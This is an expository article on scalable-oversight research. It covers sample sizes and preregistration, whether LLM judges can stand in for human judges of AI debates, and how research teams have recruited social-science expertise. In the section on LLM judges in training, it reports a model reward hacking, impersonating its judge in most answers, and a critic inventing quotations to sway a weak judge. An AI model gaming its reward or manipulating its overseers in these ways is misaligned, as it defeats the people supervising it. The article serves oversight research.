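
Preregistering the hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan lets readers see which tests the researchers had planned, but it doesn't make a hypothesis more likely to be true.

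Recchia and colleagues preregistered both of their experiments. In the main experiment, they limited themselves to three hypotheses to reduce the risk of false positives. The plan also specified that an answer counted as correct if the participant gave the right option a probability above 50%, and as half correct at exactly 50%. For the log-odds analyses, they treated any probability below 1% as 1% and any above 99% as 99%, which reduced the influence of a few extremely confident answers on the average. In their first experiment, they also planned their exclusions and recruited replacements for the people they removed.

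Recchia and colleagues found logical errors in their plan, corrected them, and listed the changes in an appendix. They could also run tests they had not planned, as long as they labelled them as exploratory. In one of these, they analysed the first 67 participants in the main experiment separately. Those who received the list did worse on all three measures (p = 0.027, 0.029 and 0.018). Without a plan, they might have reported as their headline finding that AI-generated research advice harms human judgement. But a Holm correction for just these three tests raises the smallest p-value to 0.054, and the remaining 39 participants showed no such harm.

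Carro and colleagues do not mention preregistration, and neither does the main article by Rahman and colleagues. Their results may still be right, but readers can't tell how many other analyses they might have reported.

### When looser standards make sense

Meeting strict statistical standards takes time and money, and AI models may change before a study is finished. Researchers who are still looking for a protocol worth testing can reasonably accept more false positives, provided that they follow up promising results with a confirmatory study on new participants.

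Suppose a team has 100 ideas for protocols, of which ten would raise accuracy from 60% to 70% and the rest would do nothing. Testing each properly takes 353 independent answers per condition. The team could instead start with a small trial of each idea, with 128 answers per condition, and keep any idea whose result a useless one would match only 20% of the time. This trial would still keep 80% of the good ideas. The team would then properly test the ideas it kept.

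| | Full test of every idea | Small trial, then full test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers needed | 70,600 | About 44,000 |
| Good ideas accepted, on average | 8 | 6.4 |
| Useless ideas accepted, on average | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The two-stage approach uses 38% fewer answers and accepts fewer useless protocols, but it misses more good ones. Without the second stage, the team would be left with 26 promising-looking protocols, 18 of which had no effect. Nobody has yet published such a second stage for OpenAI's cross-examination rule.

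How many false positives a team can tolerate depends on how it will use the results. Following up a useless idea wastes one study, but if a developer relied on a useless protocol to supervise an AI system, the mistake could do far more harm. Dropping a good idea because a small trial showed no benefit is harmful too, and researchers may never discover that they were wrong.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started with the right answer abandoned it less often after debates (15%) than after consultancies (31%), a preliminary result worth confirming. To detect a difference that large with 80% power, a preregistered study would need about 105 judges per condition who started with the right answer. If half of all judges started with the right answer and each judge answered one question, the study would need about 210 people per condition.

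## Whether language models can replace human judges

A study that needs 210 people per condition would be much easier to run if language models did the judging. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per answer, and at that rate 420 verdicts cost $7,350, not counting recruitment and training. Models don't drop out or get tired, and the same model can judge a question after a debate and again after a consultancy with no memory of the first session.

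Models can also make far more judgments than people can. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from LLM judges, about 150 times as many as from people. Training requires even more verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the LLM judge gives eight verdicts on each of the model's answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add that developers usually collect human ratings in advance, so the ratings may no longer suit the model when they are used. Many developers already use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the reward.

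Researchers can use a language model to predict cheaply how people would judge in an experiment, in which case the model has to make the mistakes that people make. They can also have the model take over the judging itself, and then it should make as few mistakes as possible.

### Experiments with LLM judges only

Much of the later work with LLM judges builds on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used models as "stand-ins for human judges" to reduce costs and test ideas faster. The experiment involved about five million model calls across nine sets of questions, a much wider range than any of the human debate studies covered. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

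Debate beat consultancy overall on each type of task. When the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma was also more accurate with debate than when answering alone. In subjects such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues also tested Roger's proposal to let the adviser choose its answer. Judges were about as convinced when the adviser chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When a second debater argued the other side, judges rejected wrong choices much more often but accepted right ones slightly less often.

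Even with five million calls, the results are somewhat uncertain because each set contributed only 128 questions. If a judge is right about 70% of the time on one set, the 95% interval extends about eight points in each direction. LLM judges also have biases. The Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because they favoured text from their own model family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that LLM judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy.

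Researchers now use LLM judges to rank new protocols. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two advisers look for the source of their disagreement and let either one change sides. Weaker models judged correctly 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. In the paper's mathematical analysis, the judge nearly always accepts an answer the advisers agree on, so its own ability matters little. The analysis also assumes that the advisers are sincere. Human judges might accept a consensus less readily, and that caution would be justified if the advisers were dishonest.

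### LLM judges in training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests an LLM judge in the role it would have in practice. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each solution was correct. Without a critic, the model began reward hacking, which means earning more reward without doing better work. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising.

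In the debate version, the same model also learned to argue against its own solutions. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and it did so in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. A person would probably notice this immediately, but other tricks might work on people too. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations, used capital letters for emphasis, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the first debater reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge.

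Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps an LLM judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two.

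In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. Neither was true in the other two pairings. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16% to 31% with one. The two conditions always occurred together, so it is impossible to tell from these five pairings whether one matters more.

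Researchers could measure both conditions in people before running a full debate study. The second may well not hold, since most of Recchia and colleagues' participants seem to have accepted the model's answer even when they had time to check it. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique worked as well as a full debate. This fits the human two-turn study, where counter-arguments made no difference. But the size of the benefit depended on the judge's instructions. In one pairing, a simpler prompt reduced it from 14.0 points to 7.3.

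### People and models on the same material

Three debate studies used both human and LLM judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, both kinds of judge did best with debate, next best with consultancy and worst with no help. Humans were right 88%, 78% and 60% of the time, and models 76%, 54% and 48%. Researchers who had tested only models would still have chosen debate, but they would have measured its advantage over consultancy as 22 percentage points instead of 10.

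Carro and colleagues got less consistent results. These are the accuracies of people and of models that had no assigned beliefs:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

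Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's fall in accuracy after debate were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall after debate could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but its fall after consultancy was significant. Two other small models also did worse after debate, but not significantly.

Adding more copies of a model did not reproduce the benefit of a human group either. The accuracy of majority votes rose 19 points after a debate when the judges were people, but only three points when they were groups of three Claude judges with assigned beliefs. When seven copies of Claude discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Panels of seven judges with different models and personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the study cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

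Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on their human participants, including age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when they did not. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

The last two figures make GPT-4o without a persona look like an excellent stand-in. But when it judged the same claims after the same kind of exchange, its verdict matched the person's only 67.9% of the time. Each verdict was simply true or false, so the three percentages determine how their mistakes overlapped. Out of every 100 debates:

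| | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 54 | 16 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 14 |

GPT-4o was wrong in only 14 of the 30 debates that people got wrong, though that is more than the nine expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. The personas raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about eight points but did not make it better at predicting people's judgments, which it matched 66.1% of the time.

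### Why people and models may respond differently

A language model can be a poor substitute for a lay judge when its training data contains the answers. This was probably true of many of the answers in the study by Carro and colleagues, where most of the larger models began with accuracies around 85% or higher, which left little room for a debate to improve them. In the study by Khan and colleagues, where the answers depended on a story hidden from the judges, models started at 48% and gained 28 percentage points.

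Researchers can instruct a model to hold a false belief, but an instructed belief may not have the same effect as one a person has formed over years. Debate more than doubled the accuracy of people with a false general belief. Among models instructed to hold such beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Researchers instructed the models to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave them good reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handled these competing instructions.

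Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debater is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, to learn much from it, and the smallest models too weak to follow the arguments. The 2024 results with Gemini Pro 1.5 and Gemma 7B fit this pattern. People do not fit it well, because they presumably had the largest gap and still benefited. Another explanation, from Kenton and colleagues, is that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly.

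### What a valid stand-in would have to match

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) shows that a language model can exercise good judgement and still be a poor substitute for human judges in an experiment. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The original experiment varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, but it influenced the federal judges. GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, much as law students had done in a follow-up experiment. A researcher who used GPT-4o to find out whether sympathy sways judges would have wrongly concluded that it does not.

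To show that an LLM judge can stand in for people, researchers first need to have the LLM and people judge the same items. The items should be absent from the model's training data, because otherwise a close match on old experiments may not carry over to new ones (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026, *This human study did not involve human subjects*).

The model must also rank the protocols in the same order as people do, with differences of similar size. Suppose people are right 60% of the time with both debate and consultancy, while a model is right 65% of the time with debate and 55% with consultancy. The model's average accuracy is the same as theirs, but it shows a ten-point advantage for debate that does not exist for people. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels from a model were 90% accurate but still biased the estimated effect by about 30%, because the errors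 were related to what the researchers were comparing.

Language models are particularly unreliable at reproducing null results. Hullman and colleagues discuss a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. An experiment that used such a model in place of people might well have found a benefit from Recchia and colleagues' checklist, which did not help people.

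Finally, a model can replace human judges only if it makes the same kinds of error as they do. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) describes a simple test. When a model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, researchers check whether it picked the wrong option that students pick most often. For debate, researchers could similarly record which false arguments persuade human judges and which persuade model judges.

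Studies outside oversight give mixed evidence on this:

- *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in everyday reasoning problems can make both people and models more or less accurate.
- *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) finds similar categories of error in both, but the order of the material affects models less consistently.
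- In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), 87% of the wrong digit sequences recalled by models in one set-up had the right length, compared with 55% of those recalled by people.
- *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) finds that some LLM judges of debate speeches agree with people as well as people agree with each other, yet strong models tend to give lower scores.

A model that fails these tests can still reduce the number of people a study needs. Researchers have it judge every debate, have people judge a random sample of the same debates, and use the sample to correct the model's result:

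estimated human accuracy = model's accuracy on all debates + (people's accuracy − model's accuracy) on the sample

If the model is right in 76% of all debates, and in the sample the model is right 75% of the time and people 70%, the estimate for people is 76 + (70 − 75), or 71%. This correction removes the model's bias, but how much it reduces the number of people needed depends on how well the model predicts which verdicts people get right. In the COVID-19 debates, the correlation between people being right and GPT-4o being right was only about 0.24. Even with unlimited model verdicts, weighted in the best way, the reduction would be about the square of this correlation, or 6%, so a condition that needed 210 people would still need about 198.

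### Two views of human studies

The final test of a protocol meant to help people supervise AI has to involve people. Kenton and colleagues call it "a key uncertainty" whether people will be able to follow and judge a superhuman system's arguments, and their experiment could not address it. On this view, LLM judges are useful for screening many protocols before testing the promising ones with people. But screening could also eliminate good protocols. A team that had used only Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge on Carro and colleagues' material would probably have dropped debate, which helped the human judges. Using several different models and a lenient threshold would make this less likely.

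Others may regard human studies as a side matter because models will do most of the judging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* argues that developers could plausibly use each generation of models to judge the next. Weaker models would then judge stronger ones in practice, and agreement with human verdicts would matter much less than whether the judge is right and remains hard to exploit during training. Models already compare well with people on accuracy. After the same debates, all five of the larger models in Carro and colleagues' study were right at least 79% of the time, compared with 58% for people.

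That comparison was possible because the researchers knew the answers. When nobody knows them, developers need another reason to trust the first judge in the chain, and human checks could provide one. In the debate-training experiment, the judge and the model it supervised also had similar designs and training data. If both have the same blind spot, the judge will approve the resulting mistakes, and it will take a person or a sufficiently different model to find them.

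## How research teams have obtained the expertise

A research team needs someone who knows how to run experiments on people, whether those people judge AI systems themselves or only check the AI judges. Few machine-learning researchers have this skill, so their teams have hired social scientists, collaborated with them, paid outside groups to do the research, or learned the methods by running studies.

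### OpenAI's call for social scientists

When OpenAI published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* on 19 February 2019, it announced plans to hire social scientists to work full time on human-subjects experiments. Irving and Askell wrote in the paper that most AI safety researchers had a background in machine learning, which was not enough preparation for this work. They wanted people who knew about human cognition, behaviour and ethics and could design rigorous experiments. The fields they considered relevant included experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, neuroscience and law.

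Irving led the team that followed. According to *Geoffrey Irving*, a biography from the AI safety non-profit LawZero, he has a doctorate in computer science and worked on computational physics and geometry at several companies, including Pixar. By the second half of 2019 the team was running its physics debates. It is unclear how many social scientists OpenAI hired through the call. The team soon dropped its planned comparison of protocols and looked for failures instead, and a group at NYU ran the first controlled experiments.

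Irving then moved to DeepMind, which was recruiting for one similar role in 2022, according to Vael Gates's Effective Altruism Forum post *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* (2022). Gates, a computational cognitive scientist who had run an experiment with thousands of participants, had been looking for this kind of work. An applicant told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research on people.

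This is one person's account of one vacancy. If it is typical, DeepMind first tested candidates for skills its own staff already had. An excellent experimentalist who could not program would have failed before anyone asked about experimental design, although Irving and Askell had said the work needed no background in machine learning.

### Cognitive scientists on staff

The clearest recent examples of hiring are at AISI. Konstantinos Voudouris is a cognitive scientist on its alignment team (Voudouris et al.). Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, is a research director there, covering the societal impacts of AI. Both helped write *AI alignment is a human problem*, and Voudouris also worked on the theory of juries and judge hacking. Much of their contribution to oversight has therefore been deciding which questions about human judgement need answering.

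Google DeepMind has studied how AI can assist human raters. AISI recommends a 2024 paper on this by Sophie Bridgers and colleagues to anyone planning such research. Rishub Jain, Bridgers and four others published another paper in 2026, and both also helped write *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the company's general safety plan. In a funding request, *Human-AI complementarity for identifying harm*, Jain describes about seven years at Google DeepMind, two of them on scalable oversight and the rest on projects such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. He did not come to the subject through a career in behavioural research.

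Irving has since left AISI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Irving for its podcast, lists Irving as chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence. Irving has also announced a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. One Resolution job, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, is open to people with a doctorate in cognitive science, psychology, philosophy, mathematics or machine learning, or a record of rigorous research instead. Applicants who are new to alignment can explain why they want to change fields.

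This is more welcoming to a psychologist than the interviews Gates heard about. But the post is in a philosophy team, and an applicant could meet these academic requirements without having run a study on people.

### Working with other departments

Before the 2019 call, several OpenAI researchers helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. According to OpenAI's announcement of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, political scientist Margaret Levi and their colleague Federica Carugati led the workshop. Participants continued to meet regularly afterwards. OpenAI presented this as a first step towards closer collaboration.

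Seven years later, Voudouris and colleagues published their workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's 48th annual meeting. At Stanford, AI researchers had approached social scientists, but the organisers of this workshop were mostly cognitive scientists and psychologists trying to recruit their own colleagues. In what they called "a call to arms", they argued that their field had so far had little influence on how companies develop the most advanced AI systems.

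Voudouris and colleagues planned a half-day event with six talks, three of them relevant to how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones. Small groups would then spend 30 minutes discussing a research agenda, including which experiments would most advance the field. The organisers also planned to explain how to get funding from AISI or work with it. A meeting like this costs little and helps people find collaborators, but half an hour is not enough to design an experiment.

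The study by Carro and colleagues came from a more sustained collaboration among 17 authors at institutions in Argentina, Italy, Spain and France. Several worked at IALAB, an AI laboratory in the University of Buenos Aires law faculty. Others belonged to computer science departments, a neuroscience laboratory, the Paris Brain Institute and BAISH, an AI safety group.

The team drew on several fields to design its experiment. Research on the wisdom of crowds led them to test voting and group discussion, whereas most debate studies had used one judge at a time. They modelled the discussions on a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues, so they did not have to invent and test their own format.

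Even so, the team calculated its sample size for a much larger effect than debate studies usually find and did not report a direct test of debate against consultancy with human judges. A team with members from many fields may still have no one responsible for the statistics.

### Paying outside researchers

Funders can also pay people already skilled in human-subjects experiments to study oversight in their own laboratories, which is partly why AISI set up the Alignment Project. According to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, AISI deliberately chose areas it believed the AI safety community underrated, including cognitive science.

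Besides trials of oversight protocols and ways to reduce raters' systematic errors, AISI asks for research on human auditors, who check the actions of an AI system that may be trying to cause harm. Nearly all of these actions will be harmless, so it is hard to stay alert for the rare harmful one. Auditors may also have to review code they have never seen before. AISI wants trials that compare auditing procedures and measure whether AI tools make auditors better or worse. Psychologists have studied attention during long, uneventful tasks since the 1940s, so they would bring relevant knowledge to this problem.

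In 2025 the grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI also offered computing resources and regular contact with one of its alignment researchers, which could help people who do not yet know the field's terms. UK AISI lists seven advisers to the fund, including Marcelo Mattar, a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University.

Even the smallest grant would pay for a substantial experiment. It is worth about $67,000 at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to the fund ($7.5 million in OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, £5.6 million in AISI's figures). That would buy about 3,800 answers at the $17.50 per answer that Recchia and colleagues paid. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about 1,340 answers, with ten questions per judge. Salaries cost far more than participants. One grant to the ELLIS Institute in Germany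 pays for five full-time researchers for two years.

Funded projects that study human judges are harder to find. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and supported 60. Of the three funded projects AISI describes as examples, one is developing an AI system that is safe by design, another applies the economics of incentives to AI, and the third is trying to make training more predictable. The ELLIS Institute's project studies whether models can tell when researchers are testing them.

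The closest match among the projects that grantees' institutions have described is *(Mis)aligned Preferences*, led by the Stanford statistician John Duchi. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, the project will study what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. That concerns human feedback, but not whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. UK AISI says the 60 projects include some in cognitive science, so others may be closer.

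Grants also take time. UK AISI's *How to apply* gives applicants six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced its researchers' awards on 19 February, more than five months after the deadline. UK AISI then expected to open another round in the summer. It now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026 but plans other academic grants. A psychologist who heard about the fund too late would have had to find money elsewhere.

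### Learning by running studies

The NYU group that ran the first controlled experiments on debate learned much of the method as it went. Samuel Bowman, who worked on all three studies, received a grant under "techniques for enhancing human feedback" in a round of about $16 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) dates the awards to April of that year.

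In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman credited the ideas behind his NYU group's debate research to Irving, Christiano, Amodei, Askell, Barnes and others. The OpenAI team's written reports therefore helped a group at another organisation. But practical skill is harder to pass on in writing. Even in their third study, the NYU researchers began collecting debates months before they had a consultancy condition, which ruled out random assignment. An experimental psychologist would probably have raised this problem at the planning stage.

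Irving has made a similar criticism of later work. In an online exchange with Barnes, Irving wrote that good experimental design was essential for learning from studies with people. Irving thought that the OpenAI experiments had tested protocols more stringently than some later experiments did. In another comment, Irving called later oversight experiments "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments.

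Some small groups specialise in this work. Recchia and colleagues' experiments came from Modulo Research, the company where Recchia works. A specialist group can reuse what it learned from one study in the next, as Recchia's team did when it switched from panel participants to freelancers. A university group may lose that knowledge when its students graduate.

Researchers can also learn through mentorship programmes. Jain led projects in two rounds of SPAR, which matches mentors with people who want to do AI safety research. In autumn 2025, the project spent 90% of its $18,000 on experiments with Prolific participants. For spring 2026, Jain set aside $16,000 of SPAR's $20,000 for human experiments. The team of 25 advisers and mentees also built its own website to collect ratings, because Jain considered the platforms that academics use inadequate.

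In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people working without AI help were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and the model often made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

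The researchers then showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons for each. On questions Sonnet had got wrong when tested separately, the groups' accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. This resembles Recchia and colleagues' finding that people tend to accept a model's answer even when they have time to check it.

However, Shi and colleagues caution that they cannot say the assistance caused the drop, because these comparisons are observational. They also acknowledge that no ethics board reviewed the study. The materials contained no explicit consent procedure, no information about withdrawing, and no warning that some tasks involved deception or harmful actions. The researchers stored participants' Prolific identifiers alongside their ratings.

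Voudouris was one of the four senior authors, so the team had access to a cognitive scientist. For a project like this, making one person responsible for checking the consent form and the assignment procedure before the first participant arrives may matter more. Shi and colleagues recommend that future teams pilot the whole process, from showing the question to scoring the answer, and check that it works in each condition.

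### Does AI safety need social scientists?

Gates thought that people had read too much into the title of the 2019 paper. Gates had looked for collaborators through *Seeking social science students / collaborators interested in AI existential risks*, and people with bachelor's degrees in social science sometimes asked Gates which options to pursue. In the July 2022 post, Gates argued that Irving and Askell had described a narrow role for "a few top computational / quantitative PhD-level" cognitive scientists or neuroscientists. Such a person programs, runs experiments on people, analyses data in a language such as Python, and knows enough machine learning to work with researchers in that field. Gates estimated that between zero and two of these jobs opened each year. An economist with a master's degree and no programming experience had little chance of getting one.

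The work did not appeal to Gates, who had been drawn to psychology by an interest in how humans work. Running experiments in which people imitate AI systems seemed "not really about understanding how humans work". Gates concluded that most social scientists who wanted to reduce AI risk should learn to do technical research or consider governance, operations, support roles or community building. Surveys and interviews of AI researchers were also useful, but Gates doubted that this area had room for many more people.

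The replies were mostly about other kinds of work. One commenter agreed that most people with social science doctorates should look outside AI safety research, but thought the top tenth should try it. The commenter added that, with enough funding, the field might absorb more than 5,000 social scientists over 30 years, including people who study how governments and companies make decisions about AI. Another had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government and found the sociologists on those teams "massively useful". A third argued that economists, historians and political scientists could answer many open questions in AI governance. When Gates asked for examples, this commenter suggested studying how the supply of researchers affects technology companies' progress, but agreed that general skills probably mattered more than a particular degree.

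None of these replies contradicted Gates's estimate of the number of jobs running oversight experiments. Gates's favourite criticism came from a reviewer called TJ, who objected that the post "conflates job security with true demand", because the field might need a hundred such researchers even if nobody was offering to pay them. Gates accepted that the post was about the jobs available at the time.

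TJ's distinction matters because a team without an experimental psychologist may not realise that its conditions differ in ways that spoil the comparison, and so may see no reason to hire one. The problems with random assignment in the NYU and SPAR studies suggest that the need for experimental skills was greater than the number of vacancies indicated.

Several things have changed since 2022. AISI employs cognitive scientists, the Alignment Project has asked for human experiments, and Resolution accepts psychologists for at least one post. The subject may also appeal more to people with Gates's interests. Voudouris and colleagues treat the psychology of human supervision as a research topic in its own right, and language models are now capable enough that participants in most experiments no longer have to imitate AI debaters.

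But Gates's narrower point still holds up fairly well. The known positions are few, and the known grants have mostly gone to other topics. A psychology student today has more ways into the field than in 2022, but still could not count on finding a job mainly running oversight experiments.

### What each side has to learn

The way a team obtains expertise affects who has to make one field understandable to the other. A psychologist who joins an AI laboratory has to learn its terminology, but can ask colleagues every day. Collaborators in separate departments have to agree on terms before they can agree on a design. A funder has to describe its problems so that outsiders can recognise them. Researchers who teach themselves avoid these discussions, but may not know which questions to ask.

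*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's account of a talk Irving gave in October 2025, acknowledges that alignment research can frustrate people from established disciplines because its main concepts are vague and researchers are still working out definitions. Irving and Lau recommend writing problems down concretely in the language of each discipline and stating what a simplified version leaves out.

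A psychologist could easily misunderstand Irving's remark that the experiments were underpowered "in various ways". To a psychologist, an underpowered study has too few participants, but Irving's phrase could also include questions too simple for an obfuscated argument or debaters not skilled enough to construct one. Recruiting more judges would not solve those other problems.

Learning another field's assumptions takes longer than learning its terms. A contributor to *Who understands alignment anyway* (2024), a discussion on a Columbia University statistics blog, had several times expected to be able to improve another field. Each time, the only way seemed to be spending enough time there "to internalize how they think about it". Gates spent roughly five years looking for a way to contribute to AI safety as a social scientist before settling on community building.

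A machine-learning researcher planning a first human study needs to learn about ethics review, random assignment and piloting before recruiting anyone, because mistakes in these steps cannot be repaired afterwards. The researcher should also ask a statistician to read the analysis plan before recruitment. Learning about mixed-effects models can wait a little longer, provided that the team has recruited enough judges and used enough questions, since a faulty significance test can be corrected years later if the data are available.

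A psychologist could begin by running a few debates between language models and reading them closely. The NYU group's programming experiment failed partly because its models argued badly for wrong answers, and a better-designed human study would not have fixed that. The psychologist also needs to understand judge hacking, in which training adapts a debater's arguments to the judges' mistakes. In most psychology experiments, the materials don't change in response to participants.

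Programming is useful for both tasks, and interviewers may test it. It is probably the easiest part to share with a colleague, since one person can write the software while another designs the experiment.

### Comparing teams

No study compares oversight research by teams with and without trained social scientists. The published experiments don't show what difference training made, because the teams also differed in money, time and institutional rules. Recchia and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered their experiments, while Carro and colleagues do not mention doing so. This difference may be due to training or to what a funder or employer expected. Similarly, university rules can require an ethics review whatever the researchers' backgrounds, while a small independent project may have no committee to ask.

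Author lists are a poor guide to who did what. A cognitive scientist on the list may have designed the experiment or only commented on the final draft. Degrees can also mislead, since someone with a doctorate in computer science may have spent years running studies on people.

A fairer test would compare plans for an experiment, without recruiting participants to run it. Several teams could each plan the same experiment, with a randomly chosen half receiving a few hours of advice from an experimental psychologist. Independent experts who did not know which teams had received advice could then count the serious flaws in each plan. A funder could do this with shortlisted applicants. AISI already worked with its 101 shortlisted applicants to improve their plans before choosing which to fund.
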